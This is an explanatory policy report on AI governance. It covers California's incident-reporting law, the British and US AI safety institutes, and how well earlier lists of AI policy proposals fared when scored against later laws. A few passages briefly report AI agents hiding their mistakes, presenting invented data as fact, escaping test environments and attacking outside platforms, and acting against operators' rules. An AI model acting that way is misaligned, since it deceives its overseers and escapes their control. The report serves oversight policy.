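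Incident reporting appealed to people who disagree about which AI risks matter, and legislators could vote for it without believing that AI is dangerous. Shaffer Shane's examples include people wrongly losing benefits, harm from AI companions and attempts to make biological weapons. McGregor let different groups add their own classifications to the database because the Partnership on AI's members often could not agree. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence when acting too early and acting too late are both risky.

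The votes fit this explanation. SB 53 first passed the state Senate 37 to 0, and Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025) records final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. But legislators voted on the whole law, so the counts don't measure support for incident reporting alone. The law also mainly serves people worried about catastrophes, since an AI system wrongly denying someone benefits would not count as an incident.

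### Does an easy law collect much?

The features that made the reporting duty easy to pass also limit which incidents it covers. In November 2026, Newsom's office referred to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and attacked outside platforms. SB 53 would not clearly require developers to report any of these that injured nobody and fell short of a catastrophe. California has not yet published how many reports it has received, so the Hugging Face and RubyGems cases are better evidence of the problem than any statistics.

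Companies have sometimes voluntarily disclosed more than the law requires. In September, OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour, including agents that hid their mistakes and presented invented data as fact, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Few of these would clearly have met California's definition of a critical safety incident. The main argument for a legal duty is that a company that discloses voluntarily can stop when disclosure becomes embarrassing.

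A weak law can also make a stronger one easier to pass. California already has a portal and an office for receiving reports, so legislators can widen the definition without creating a new system. Two days after OpenAI published its reports, Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials how to extend the definition to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would expand reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

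The Institute for Law & AI proposes that developers report any autonomous cyberattack by a model, or any escape from its developer's controls, whether or not it causes harm. The proposal would also add near-miss reporting, investigations and confidential warnings to other developers. These changes would bring California much closer to the aviation model. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on AI safety legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

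## Did anyone foresee government AI safety institutes?

In the autumn of 2023, the British and US governments each announced an institute to test advanced AI models for dangers before release. Two years earlier, researchers had argued that governments should measure AI systems themselves. But nobody seems to have proposed this kind of institute, which can test models but can't block them, until Britain had nearly set one up.

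### Measuring AI and testing models are separate proposals

The clearest early case for measurement is *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argued that companies deploy AI faster than governments can respond, partly because officials lack detailed, timely information. Without it, they warned, governments could have no tools to deal with harmful systems that companies release. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run the main monitoring projects themselves and contract out the rest. Some of these projects, such as counting research papers to gauge a country's competitiveness, had little to do with testing models.

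Governments already did some of this. NIST, the US standards agency, had tested commercial face recognition software since the early 2000s. Whittlestone and Clark extended the idea to AI in general and to its effects on society. They proposed a set of monitoring projects, not an institute that would examine each powerful new model before its release.

Calls for a specialist AI agency are older, but most were for a regulator. In 2014 the law professor Ryan Calo proposed a Federal Robotics Commission, mainly to advise other parts of government. In 2016 Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe, and Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* called for one that could keep potentially dangerous algorithms off the market until trials had shown they were safe. In April 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked for national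 AI agencies with enforcement powers. Under the same-lever rule, these proposals count as at most half a match for the later institutes, because governments adopted the testing but not the power to approve or refuse systems.

The nearest match came from the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank. On 13 June 2023, *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) called for "Sentinel", a national laboratory to research and test safe AI. Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues wrote the report, and Blair and Hague, politicians from opposing parties, put their names to it. James Phillips had been a science adviser in Downing Street. *A New National Purpose* argued that controlling AI would probably remain an unsolved research problem, so regulators would need to work unusually closely with researchers. It also argued that the government's existing advisers had lost touch,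 since none had noticed large language models until ChatGPT was headline news.

Sentinel would have been more powerful than anything Britain built. *Tony Blair Institute AI Safety Work* reproduces a passage describing it as an elite public laboratory with close links to companies, at the centre of a scheme that other countries could join. The laboratory was meant to become the "brain" of both a British and an international regulator.

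### How Britain got its institute

The British government launched the Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in April 2023, before the Sentinel report came out. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The taskforce's original job was mostly industrial. It was supposed to build up Britain's own capability in these models and encourage public services to use them.

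The emphasis moved to safety within about two months. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and on 7 June he announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. On 12 June he said that the three companies had promised the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. The Sentinel report appeared on 13 June.

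On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the taskforce's chair. Two months earlier he had warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to build "God-like AI". Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister, as Blair and Hague had recommended, but their report came out only five days before his appointment, too late to have been the reason. Over the summer Hogarth hired AI researchers, and in September the government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce.

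Sunak announced on 26 October 2023 that the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. A smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release.

Britain's policy window was open before the summit, with the money, the chair, the research staff and the promises of access already in place. The summit did set a deadline, and hosting the first global meeting on AI safety gave the government good reason to make its temporary taskforce permanent.

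But there was no finished plan ready when the opportunity came, either. Officials set up a taskforce for one purpose and found a better one for it within weeks, as ChatGPT and then GPT-4 changed what ministers worried about. Someone who had read Whittlestone and Clark in 2022 might have predicted that governments would measure AI more closely, but could hardly have predicted this institute. The measurement paper was published 26 months before Sunak's announcement, and the Sentinel report four and a half months before it.

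### How the idea spread

The Bletchley summit probably mattered more abroad. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November, the day the summit opened. Two days earlier, Biden had signed an executive order directing NIST to write guidelines for testing AI. NIST would probably have done much of this work without the summit, but the summit likely explains the institute's timing and name.

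Other governments then had a working example to copy. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, several agreed to connect their institutes. The resulting network first met in San Francisco that November. Its members were the European Union and nine countries, including Japan, Kenya and Singapore. The network has since dropped "safety institutes" from its name and now describes its subject as measurement, evaluation and science.

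*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared seven jurisdictions against 15 policies in February 2025. Canada, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States had an AI governance institute, while Brazil and China had only proposed partial versions. No other policy was fully in place in more than three of the seven. Creating an institute was also almost the only policy on the list that required nothing of AI developers, which is a likely reason for its popularity.

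The number of institutes has grown since. Chinese research institutions launched a joint counterpart for international work that same month, and Australia announced an institute in November 2025. Japan, Singapore and France, which Casper and colleagues did not cover, already had one. South Korea's AI Basic Act gave the country's institute a statutory basis when it took effect in January 2026.

The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Office can demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. The office is therefore much closer to the regulators that Scherer and Tutt imagined than to the British institute.

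### New names and narrower tasks

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The US institute was more vulnerable to a change of government, since Trump had revoked the executive order behind it. Casper and colleagues thought it might close. Instead, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes his complaint that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security.

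In the autumn of 2026, CAISI officially became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name. This followed Trump's order that agencies replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", a change that TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* calls linguistic.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
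|---|---|---|
| Main task | Testing models and researching serious risks with security implications | Testing US and foreign models for national security risks, and helping industry write voluntary standards |
| Yearly funding | Roughly $80–90 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| Legal footing | No statute and no direct regulatory powers | No statute and no regulatory powers |
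| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Grade on the adoption scale | Executive policy | Executive policy |

Britain's institute has a new name and a narrower remit, but its staff still test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release. The Sentinel report proposed a laboratory that would do this testing and also serve as the technical core of a regulator, which the institute never became. The institute matches Whittlestone and Clark's older proposal less well, because they wanted governments to track AI's effects on society as well as its capabilities, and the narrower remit leaves out much of the work on social effects.

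CAISI is a harder case because it has two duties. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it must evaluate models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". These duties could conflict, since finding a danger in an American model could give foreign governments a reason to regulate it. CAISI still counts as the lever because it is a public body that tests advanced models, but nobody who proposed the lever asked for the second duty.

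CAISI's work has been slightly broader than its official task. In October 2026 CAISI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act against their operators' rules. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the document defines both incidents and "near-misses" and advises developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. Loss of control, a central worry of the safety researchers who welcomed the institutes in 2023, has returned as a concern under the administration that removed "safety" from the US institute's name.

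### Access to models, and influence over decisions

Voluntary access was slow to produce results. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that most leading companies had still not let the British institute test their models before release, despite the promises made in 2023. By the end of 2024, the British and US institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Both companies had signed agreements with the US institute that year. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements with it by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

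In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump gave the arrangement some official backing by asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government tests up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model helped change minds in the White House. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The administration finished the detailed framework for these tests in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

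Testing a model is of little use if decision-makers ignore the results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, found that CAISI was peripheral to that summer's biggest decisions: putting export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delaying and then approving OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company had to take it offline, but advisers close to the president made the decision among themselves.

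The British institute did better than CAISI, though it had no more legal power. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for these models list several weaknesses found by the British testers and none found by CAISI. Transformer attributes part of the difference to the British institute's connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Leung had earlier helped to found the Centre for the Governance of AI, so a strategy researcher ended up helping to run the policy, as happened with US chip controls.

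CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet 2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July and that the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to its science and cybersecurity chiefs, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

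Critics fear that this will let politics influence the findings. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Outsiders will struggle to judge who is right, because in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) slightly overstates the restriction by reporting that the centre has stopped publishing its research. The centre helped to issue recommended practices in October, though these were general advice and contained no test results.

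None of this changes CAISI's grade, because the center was executive policy in November 2023 and still is, although its staff have lost much of their independence and public voice. A 2021 prediction that the US government would be testing frontier models by 2026 would have been right. A further prediction that officials would rely on those tests, as Whittlestone and Clark hoped, would have been mostly wrong about the United States and closer to right about Britain.

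### A budget of $10 million

In a 2026 report on the automation of AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that co-organised the open letter on DNA screening, recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year. IFP had earlier paired that figure with a staff of 184. It also wants CAISI to have staff working inside the leading AI companies and a direct line to a senior official. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, suggested funding of $50–100 million.

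CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is 12% of IFP's minimum. The $10 million was a maximum, since the statement accompanying the spending bill allows "up to $10,000,000", as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. A government technology fund has also lent CAISI $10 million over two years, which brings the yearly total to about $15 million, or 18% of IFP's minimum.

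IFP is asking the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, to spend several times CAISI's budget. That is about what Britain already spends. The Associated Press puts the US allocation at about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer, which counts the loan in the US total, says that Britain spends almost six times as much, which implies a little under $90 million.

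Few people in Congress openly oppose the centre. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican member, to write CAISI into law with $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks it needs closer to $100 million. He has said it would be unhealthy for every new administration to start its own agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supports making the centre permanent and giving it more money.

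The committee could not offer more than $20 million because House rules stopped it from exceeding a limit set by the Appropriations Committee. Four senators from both parties introduced a separate bill in February, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. An earlier version cleared a Senate committee in 2024 but went no further. Congress has passed neither bill, and even if it passed Obernolte's, it would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

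## How do lists of proposals written in advance score when every item is checked?

Governments adopted chip export controls, DNA screening and incident reporting at least in part, so these cases can't show how often researchers' proposals fail. Checking every item on a list written in advance can reveal this because the list includes the failures. Three such lists are Muehlhauser's 12 ideas for US AI policy from April 2023, ten recommendations that 59 researchers published in April 2020, and 12 recommendations from 2019 by the AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies the social effects of AI. The share of proposals adopted ranges from 0% to 80%, depending mainly on what counts as adoption.

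In the tables, an item earns one point if a policy matches all of it under the same-lever rule, and half a point if a policy matches part of it. The strict count includes only federal rules that bind people outside government and were in force in early December 2026. The lenient count adds state rules and rules that a government later withdrew. Neither count includes laws whose duties have not yet taken effect.

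### Muehlhauser's 12 ideas

Muehlhauser, who was also on Anthropic's board when he published his list, offered the ideas as personal guesses about which US policies would reduce existential risk from AI. He thought none was detailed enough to implement immediately. He didn't claim the ideas were original or say which were the most tractable, so checking the list shows how a well-informed set of goals fared, not how well he could forecast.

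Seven of the 12 ideas have at least a partial match in a binding US rule, and nearly all of those matches are debatable.

He wanted export controls on the most capable models and limits on access through an API, the interface that lets customers' software use a model remotely. The closest match is the control on model weights in the Biden administration's Diffusion rule. The Commerce Department believed that no existing model met the criteria, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. The Trump administration never enforced the rule but did not formally rescind it until November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Anyone who scored the list that October from the published regulations alone would have found the control still in them. The proposal earns half a point on the lenient count because the control made exceptions for allies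 and did not cover API access.

The government briefly restricted API access in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes this as a novel use of export law, since the department had long advised that remote access to software was not an export. Anthropic could not separate out foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). A letter to one company is not a general rule, and National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. The letter therefore adds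 nothing to the item's score, but a more generous scorer could count it and give the item a full point.

Muehlhauser's proposal that the government track all cutting-edge chips and license every large cluster is the only item that scores on the strict count. It gets half a point for the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres, which includes licences and shipment reports. Holland & Knight note that the rule counts linked data centres as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster across several sites. Half a point is generous, because the proposal also covered clusters in the United States.

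The proposal on frontier models also had two parts, tracking their development and licensing it. Biden's 2023 order made companies report large training runs until Trump revoked it, so the proposal earns half a point on the lenient count. New York will require the largest developers to register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, but registering is not the same as getting a licence to train a model.

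California's SB 53 partly matches Muehlhauser's proposals on information security and testing. The safety frameworks it requires must cover how developers protect unreleased model weights, but each developer chooses its own level of protection, whereas Muehlhauser wanted "extra-stringent" requirements. The law also requires summaries of risk assessments, which partly meet the testing proposal, but it does not require an independent auditor.

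Illinois requires annual audits of AI companies, starting in January 2028 according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The Paypers gives the date as 2027, but only some of the law's other duties begin then. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit, but National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* doesn't list one among the law's main requirements. The confusion may come from an earlier version of the New York law, which Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes as requiring annual audits. The Illinois audits may not fully match Muehlhauser's proposal either, because he wanted an independent auditor to evaluate the model itself, and the Illinois auditors will check whether a company followed its own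 framework.

Incident reporting earns the only full point because California adopted it. Muehlhauser asked only for "certain kinds" of reporting, so California's rules can count in full. He also wanted regulators to hear about near misses, which California mostly leaves out, so a stricter scorer would give half a point. The House of Representatives approved a federal reporting programme in July 2026, but only for AI systems that the Defense Department develops or uses, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

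The liability proposal earns half a point because of California's AB 316, which since January 2026 has barred a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. This answers one of the questions Muehlhauser had in mind, since he wanted liability law to address models that carry out actions, but it leaves most of the others open. In November 2026, a business leaders' group was still calling for AI liability rules, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

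### The five that scored nothing

No US rule requires security features on AI chips or a way to shut down large clusters quickly. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was only considering emergency "kill switches" in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). The June letter to Anthropic had a similar effect, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, complained that the United States could "turn off the switch". But the letter cut off access to finished models, while Muehlhauser wanted a way to cut power to the computers that train them.

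The remaining three ideas were to fund AI safety research, fund defensive security research, and create an antitrust safe harbour so that developers could cooperate on safety without breaking competition law. None would bind anyone outside government, so it is unfair to score them by whether they became binding rules. Excluding them would raise the lenient rate from 33% to 44%.

Congress had done little on any of the three by late 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the House science committee approved 11 AI bills from a package that included research funding, but none had reached the House floor by September. Representative Sam Liccardo said he had yet to see a serious AI bill get that far. The security research proposal is also too vague to test. Muehlhauser wrote that "even the broadest funding strategy would help", and the federal government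 was already funding cybersecurity research before 2023.

### What Cowen expected

The economist Tyler Cowen replied to the list at the time. He accepted some of the ideas if the government applied them liberally, and pointed out that new iPhones also need regulatory approval, which hasn't slowed progress much. He opposed making AI developers liable for harm. He objected most to the chip security features, which he thought would lead to a "complete surveillance society" for computers. He hoped the country would rise up against such ideas, "or perhaps more likely that they die stillborn".

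That remark is closer to a forecast than anything on the list itself, and so far it is correct, but that could change soon. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department may be able to choose between inspections and a mechanism built into the chip, as it could under the March version that Rehman quotes. Cowen would still be right if the department chose inspections, but if it chose a built-in mechanism, Muehlhauser's idea would have survived.

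Cowen deserves only a little credit for this. On the strict count, a sceptic who expected all 12 ideas to fail would have been right about 11 and half right about the other. Predicting which ideas will fail is harder when many others succeed, and on the lenient count Cowen picked one of the five that failed.

| Muehlhauser's idea | Status in December 2026 | Strict | Lenient | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
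| Export controls on frontier models | Control on model weights adopted in 2025, never enforced, rescinded in November 2026 | 0 | ½ | Holland & Knight |
| Security features on chips | Not required, though a bill that could lead to them is close to passing | 0 | 0 | Eastland |
| Chip tracking and cluster licences | Licences for some overseas data centres, with limited shipment reports | ½ | ½ | Holland & Knight |
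| Tracking and licensing of frontier models | Federal reporting ended in January 2025, and no licence exists | 0 | ½ | Biden's Executive Order 14110 |
| Information security | California developers must publish and follow their own security practices | 0 | ½ | California's SB 53 |
| Testing, with an independent auditor | California requires summaries of risk assessments, and Illinois audits start in 2028 | 0 | ½ | SB 53 and National Law Review |
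| Funding for safety research | Small federal testing budget, with research bills pending | 0 | 0 | Saxena |
| Funding for defensive security research | Too broad to test | 0 | 0 | Muehlhauser |
| Antitrust safe harbour | Not adopted | 0 | 0 | Saxena, on the lack of floor votes |
| Incident reporting | Law in California since January 2026 | 0 | 1 | The Paypers |
| Developer liability | California bars one defence | 0 | ½ | California's AB 316 |
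| Rapid shutdown of clusters | Not adopted, though New York is considering kill switches | 0 | 0 | Infobae |
| **Total** | | **½ (4%)** | **4 (33%)** | |

### Ten recommendations from 2020

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues wanted AI developers to make claims that outsiders could check, such as that a translation service keeps documents private. Their recommendations grew out of a workshop in April 2019. Several of the 59 authors, including Flynn, Khan and Leung, also appear in the history of other levers.

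Nine of the ten recommendations were addressed at least partly to companies, researchers or standards bodies. The last, on computing power for universities, was addressed only to government funders. Counting laws is therefore the wrong test for most of this list, so the table also scores whether anyone carried out each recommendation.

| Recommendation | Status in December 2026 | Done as asked | Lenient count |
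|---|---|---|---|
| A task force on third-party auditing | Brundage founded a non-profit, AVERI, to research such audits in January 2026, but it is not the coalition's task force he proposed | ½ | 0 |
| Red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave | OpenAI and Anthropic publish results with major models, and California requires summaries of risk assessments | 1 | ½ |
| Bounties for finding bias and safety flaws | Twitter ran a bias bounty in 2021, and Anthropic launched a safety bounty in 2024 | 1 | 0 |
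| Sharing of AI incidents | OpenAI published six reports in September 2026, and California requires some reports to the state | 1 | ½ |
| Standards for audit trails in safety-critical AI | The standards body ISO has worked on one for AI logs, and the EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, but the Commission proposed a delay | ½ | 0 |
| Support for interpretability research, which studies how models work internally | Anthropic and other developers fund it | 1 | 0 |
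| Tools for privacy-preserving machine learning | Meta released one, Opacus, in 2020, but common performance standards are less developed | ½ | 0 |
| Security features in AI chips | Nvidia's H100 can keep data and models hidden from the owner of the server | 1 | 0 |
| A detailed account of one project's compute | Meta published the total for Llama 3.1, with less detail than the authors wanted | ½ | 0 |
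| More computing power for academic researchers | The National Science Foundation began a national pilot in January 2024 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **8 (80%)** | **1 (10%)** |

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. Brundage and colleagues wrote that some of the mechanisms already existed and needed extending or scaling up. Funders were already paying for interpretability research, and developers already had privacy tools. Several authors also worked at companies that could act on the advice, including OpenAI and Google, and it takes less foresight to predict that your employer will follow your recommendation than to predict an act of Congress.

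Chip security is on both this list and Muehlhauser's, with opposite results. Brundage and colleagues asked industry and universities to develop security features, which Nvidia was willing to sell because customers who rent chips want to protect their data. Muehlhauser wanted the government to require features that it could use to monitor chips, limit their use or switch them off, and Nvidia campaigned against compulsory off switches.

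The two lists also differ on computing power for academics. Brundage and colleagues wanted more of it so researchers could check companies' claims. Muehlhauser left a national research cloud off his list because he guessed that it would speed up AI research in general and let more people train dangerously large models. The government launched a pilot of the cloud nine months after he published. New York has also created Empire AI, a computing consortium that includes universities, and promoted it in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*.

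### A list from another tradition

The AI Now Institute worked on harms that AI was already causing. *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) contains 12 recommendations meant to address uses of AI that widen inequality. None concerns frontier models or extinction, and they were written for a wider audience, including regulators, state legislators, companies, unions and academics. The full list is in the AI Now Institute's *2019 AI Now Report* (2019).

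| Recommendation | Status in December 2026 | Lenient count | Any adoption anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban affect recognition, which claims to detect emotions or personality, in important decisions | The EU has banned emotion recognition at work and in schools since February 2025, with exceptions | 0 | ½ |
| Halt facial recognition in sensitive settings | Portland, Oregon, restricted its use by city agencies and private businesses in 2020, but there is no general halt | ½ | ½ |
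| Change the AI industry's structure to address racism and misogyny | Too broad to score | 0 | 0 |
| Move bias research beyond technical fixes | Too broad to score | 0 | 0 |
| Mandate public disclosure of AI's climate impact | The EU AI Act makes developers document models' energy use, but for regulators | 0 | ½ |
| Let workers contest exploitative AI | California has restricted warehouse quotas since 2022 | ½ | ½ |
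| Let tech workers know what they are building and contest harmful uses | California's SB 53 protects AI employees who report serious dangers | ½ | ½ |
| Expand state biometric privacy laws to cover companies and government | Colorado's law has applied to companies since July 2025 | ½ | ½ |
| Regulate links between public and private surveillance | Too broad to score | 0 | 0 |
| Add climate, health and displacement to algorithmic impact assessments | No general adoption | 0 | 0 |
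| Document the origins and risks of models and data | Developers commonly publish model documentation, and California requires summaries of training data | ½ | 1 |
| Require consent for personal data in health-related AI | Washington State requires consent for many uses of health data, AI included | ½ | ½ |
| **Total** | | **3 (25%)** | **4½ (38%)** |

The facial recognition item would have scored higher without the same-lever rule. AI Now Institute's *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* reported that San Francisco had passed the first ban in May 2019 and that two more cities had followed. Those bans came before the annual report, so the report gets no credit for foreseeing them. Portland's rules are better evidence because they came later and also covered private businesses.

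Half a point for the recommendation on tech workers is generous. The recommendation was mainly that companies should tell engineers how customers use their work, so that an engineer would know whether an image recognition tool was guiding disaster relief or weapons. California's law protects some employees who report a danger, but it doesn't help them find out about it.

The most successful item was the proposal that researchers routinely use two existing documentation templates, model cards and datasheets. California's AB 2013 went further on data documentation by requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Saxena reports that a federal bill would override that law, so this success may not last.

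### How the hit rate moves

| What counts as adoption | Muehlhauser, 12 items | Brundage and colleagues, 10 items | AI Now, 12 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A binding federal rule in force | ½ (4%) | 0 | 0 |
| Any binding US rule, including withdrawn ones | 4 (33%) | 1 (10%) | 3 (25%) |
| Any adoption anywhere, including voluntary action | 7½ (63%) | 8 (80%) | 4½ (38%) |

Muehlhauser's list does best if only laws count, and Brundage and colleagues' does best if voluntary action counts too, so someone could make either group seem to have better foresight by choosing the standard. On the loosest standard, Muehlhauser's list gains a full point for each kind of research funding, such as the alignment research that Britain's AI Security Institute pays for. The list also gains half a point each for chip security features that companies sell voluntarily, the EU's security requirements, and the independent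 testing that British and US government institutes do with companies' consent.

Giving half points for partial matches also obscures how much the score depends on what counts as a match. A think tank could honestly report a rate of 8%, because only one of Muehlhauser's ideas has a complete match in a binding US rule, or 58%, because seven have at least a partial match.

More of Muehlhauser's list is in force in the EU than at the US federal level, although he was not writing for the EU. The EU AI Act's duties on notification, security, testing and incident reporting score three points, or 25%, while US federal rules score half a point. If he had written the same list for the EU, it would look like a much better forecast of binding law. He focused on the United States because the leading companies were there, and he wrote that he knew much less about politics elsewhere.

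Vaguely worded items usually score better. A single extra report would satisfy a proposal to "share more information" about incidents, but nobody has required an "off switch" that cuts the power to a data centre, which would be easy to recognise. The more precise proposals were often more demanding too, so their precision may not be the only reason they did worse. Very broad items can also lose points, as AI Now's call to change the whole industry did, because no single policy could count as having done it.

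The score also depends on when the list is checked. A federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to report safety incidents and accept independent review. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that an earlier draft required audits every six months. Lau and colleagues report that one of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is reworking it. If the bill became law and its duties took effect, Muehlhauser's strict score would rise from half a point to at least two. That increase would come from a single law and would provide no new evidence of how well he chose his ideas in 2023.

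### Why three lists are not enough

These three lists are not a random sample. People remember a list partly because some of its proposals were adopted, so forgotten lists from the same years may have scored worse. The lists also differ in age. AI Now's recommendations have had about seven years to be adopted and Muehlhauser's less than four, so a direct comparison of their adoption rates reflects both the quality of the ideas and the time available.

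The successes within a list are not independent either. California's SB 53 accounts for two of the four points on Muehlhauser's lenient count, for security, testing and incident reporting. If the governor had vetoed it, the rate would have fallen from 33% to 17%. Even if the 12 ideas were independent, four successes would be consistent with a true rate from about 10% to 65%.

Scoring depends on judgement, which hindsight can distort. Changing four of the half points on Muehlhauser's lenient count to zeros would halve his score. A fairer test would have one group write down exactly what would count as adoption for each item when the list came out, and a second group check the results years later. Nobody did this for any of the three lists.

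The policies that Muehlhauser considered but deliberately left off his list are a useful comparison, because he judged them at the same time as the ones he recommended. He left out chip export controls, which the federal government has since tightened, and a national research cloud, which it has launched as a pilot. The government has gone further with both than with almost anything he recommended, so his judgement of which policies were desirable was a poor guide to which ones it would adopt.

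## Why did licensing and strict liability stall while disclosure rules passed?

In 2023, some of the most prominent people in AI asked the US government to license the most powerful models. No US government has done so, and none has made AI developers strictly liable, which would require them to pay for harm their systems cause even if they were careful. The best evidence of why comes from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a demanding bill on frontier models in September 2024 and signed a milder one by the same senator a year later.

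### The case for a licence

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, wanted safety reviews like those for new drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and asked Congress to regulate risky uses of AI instead. That September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that included licensing, but Congress never passed it.

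*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a more detailed case for licensing two months after the hearing. It argued that models can develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is widely used, and that a stolen or openly released model spreads quickly. Licensing lets a regulator check a developer's precautions before any harm occurs, rather than fining the developer afterwards.

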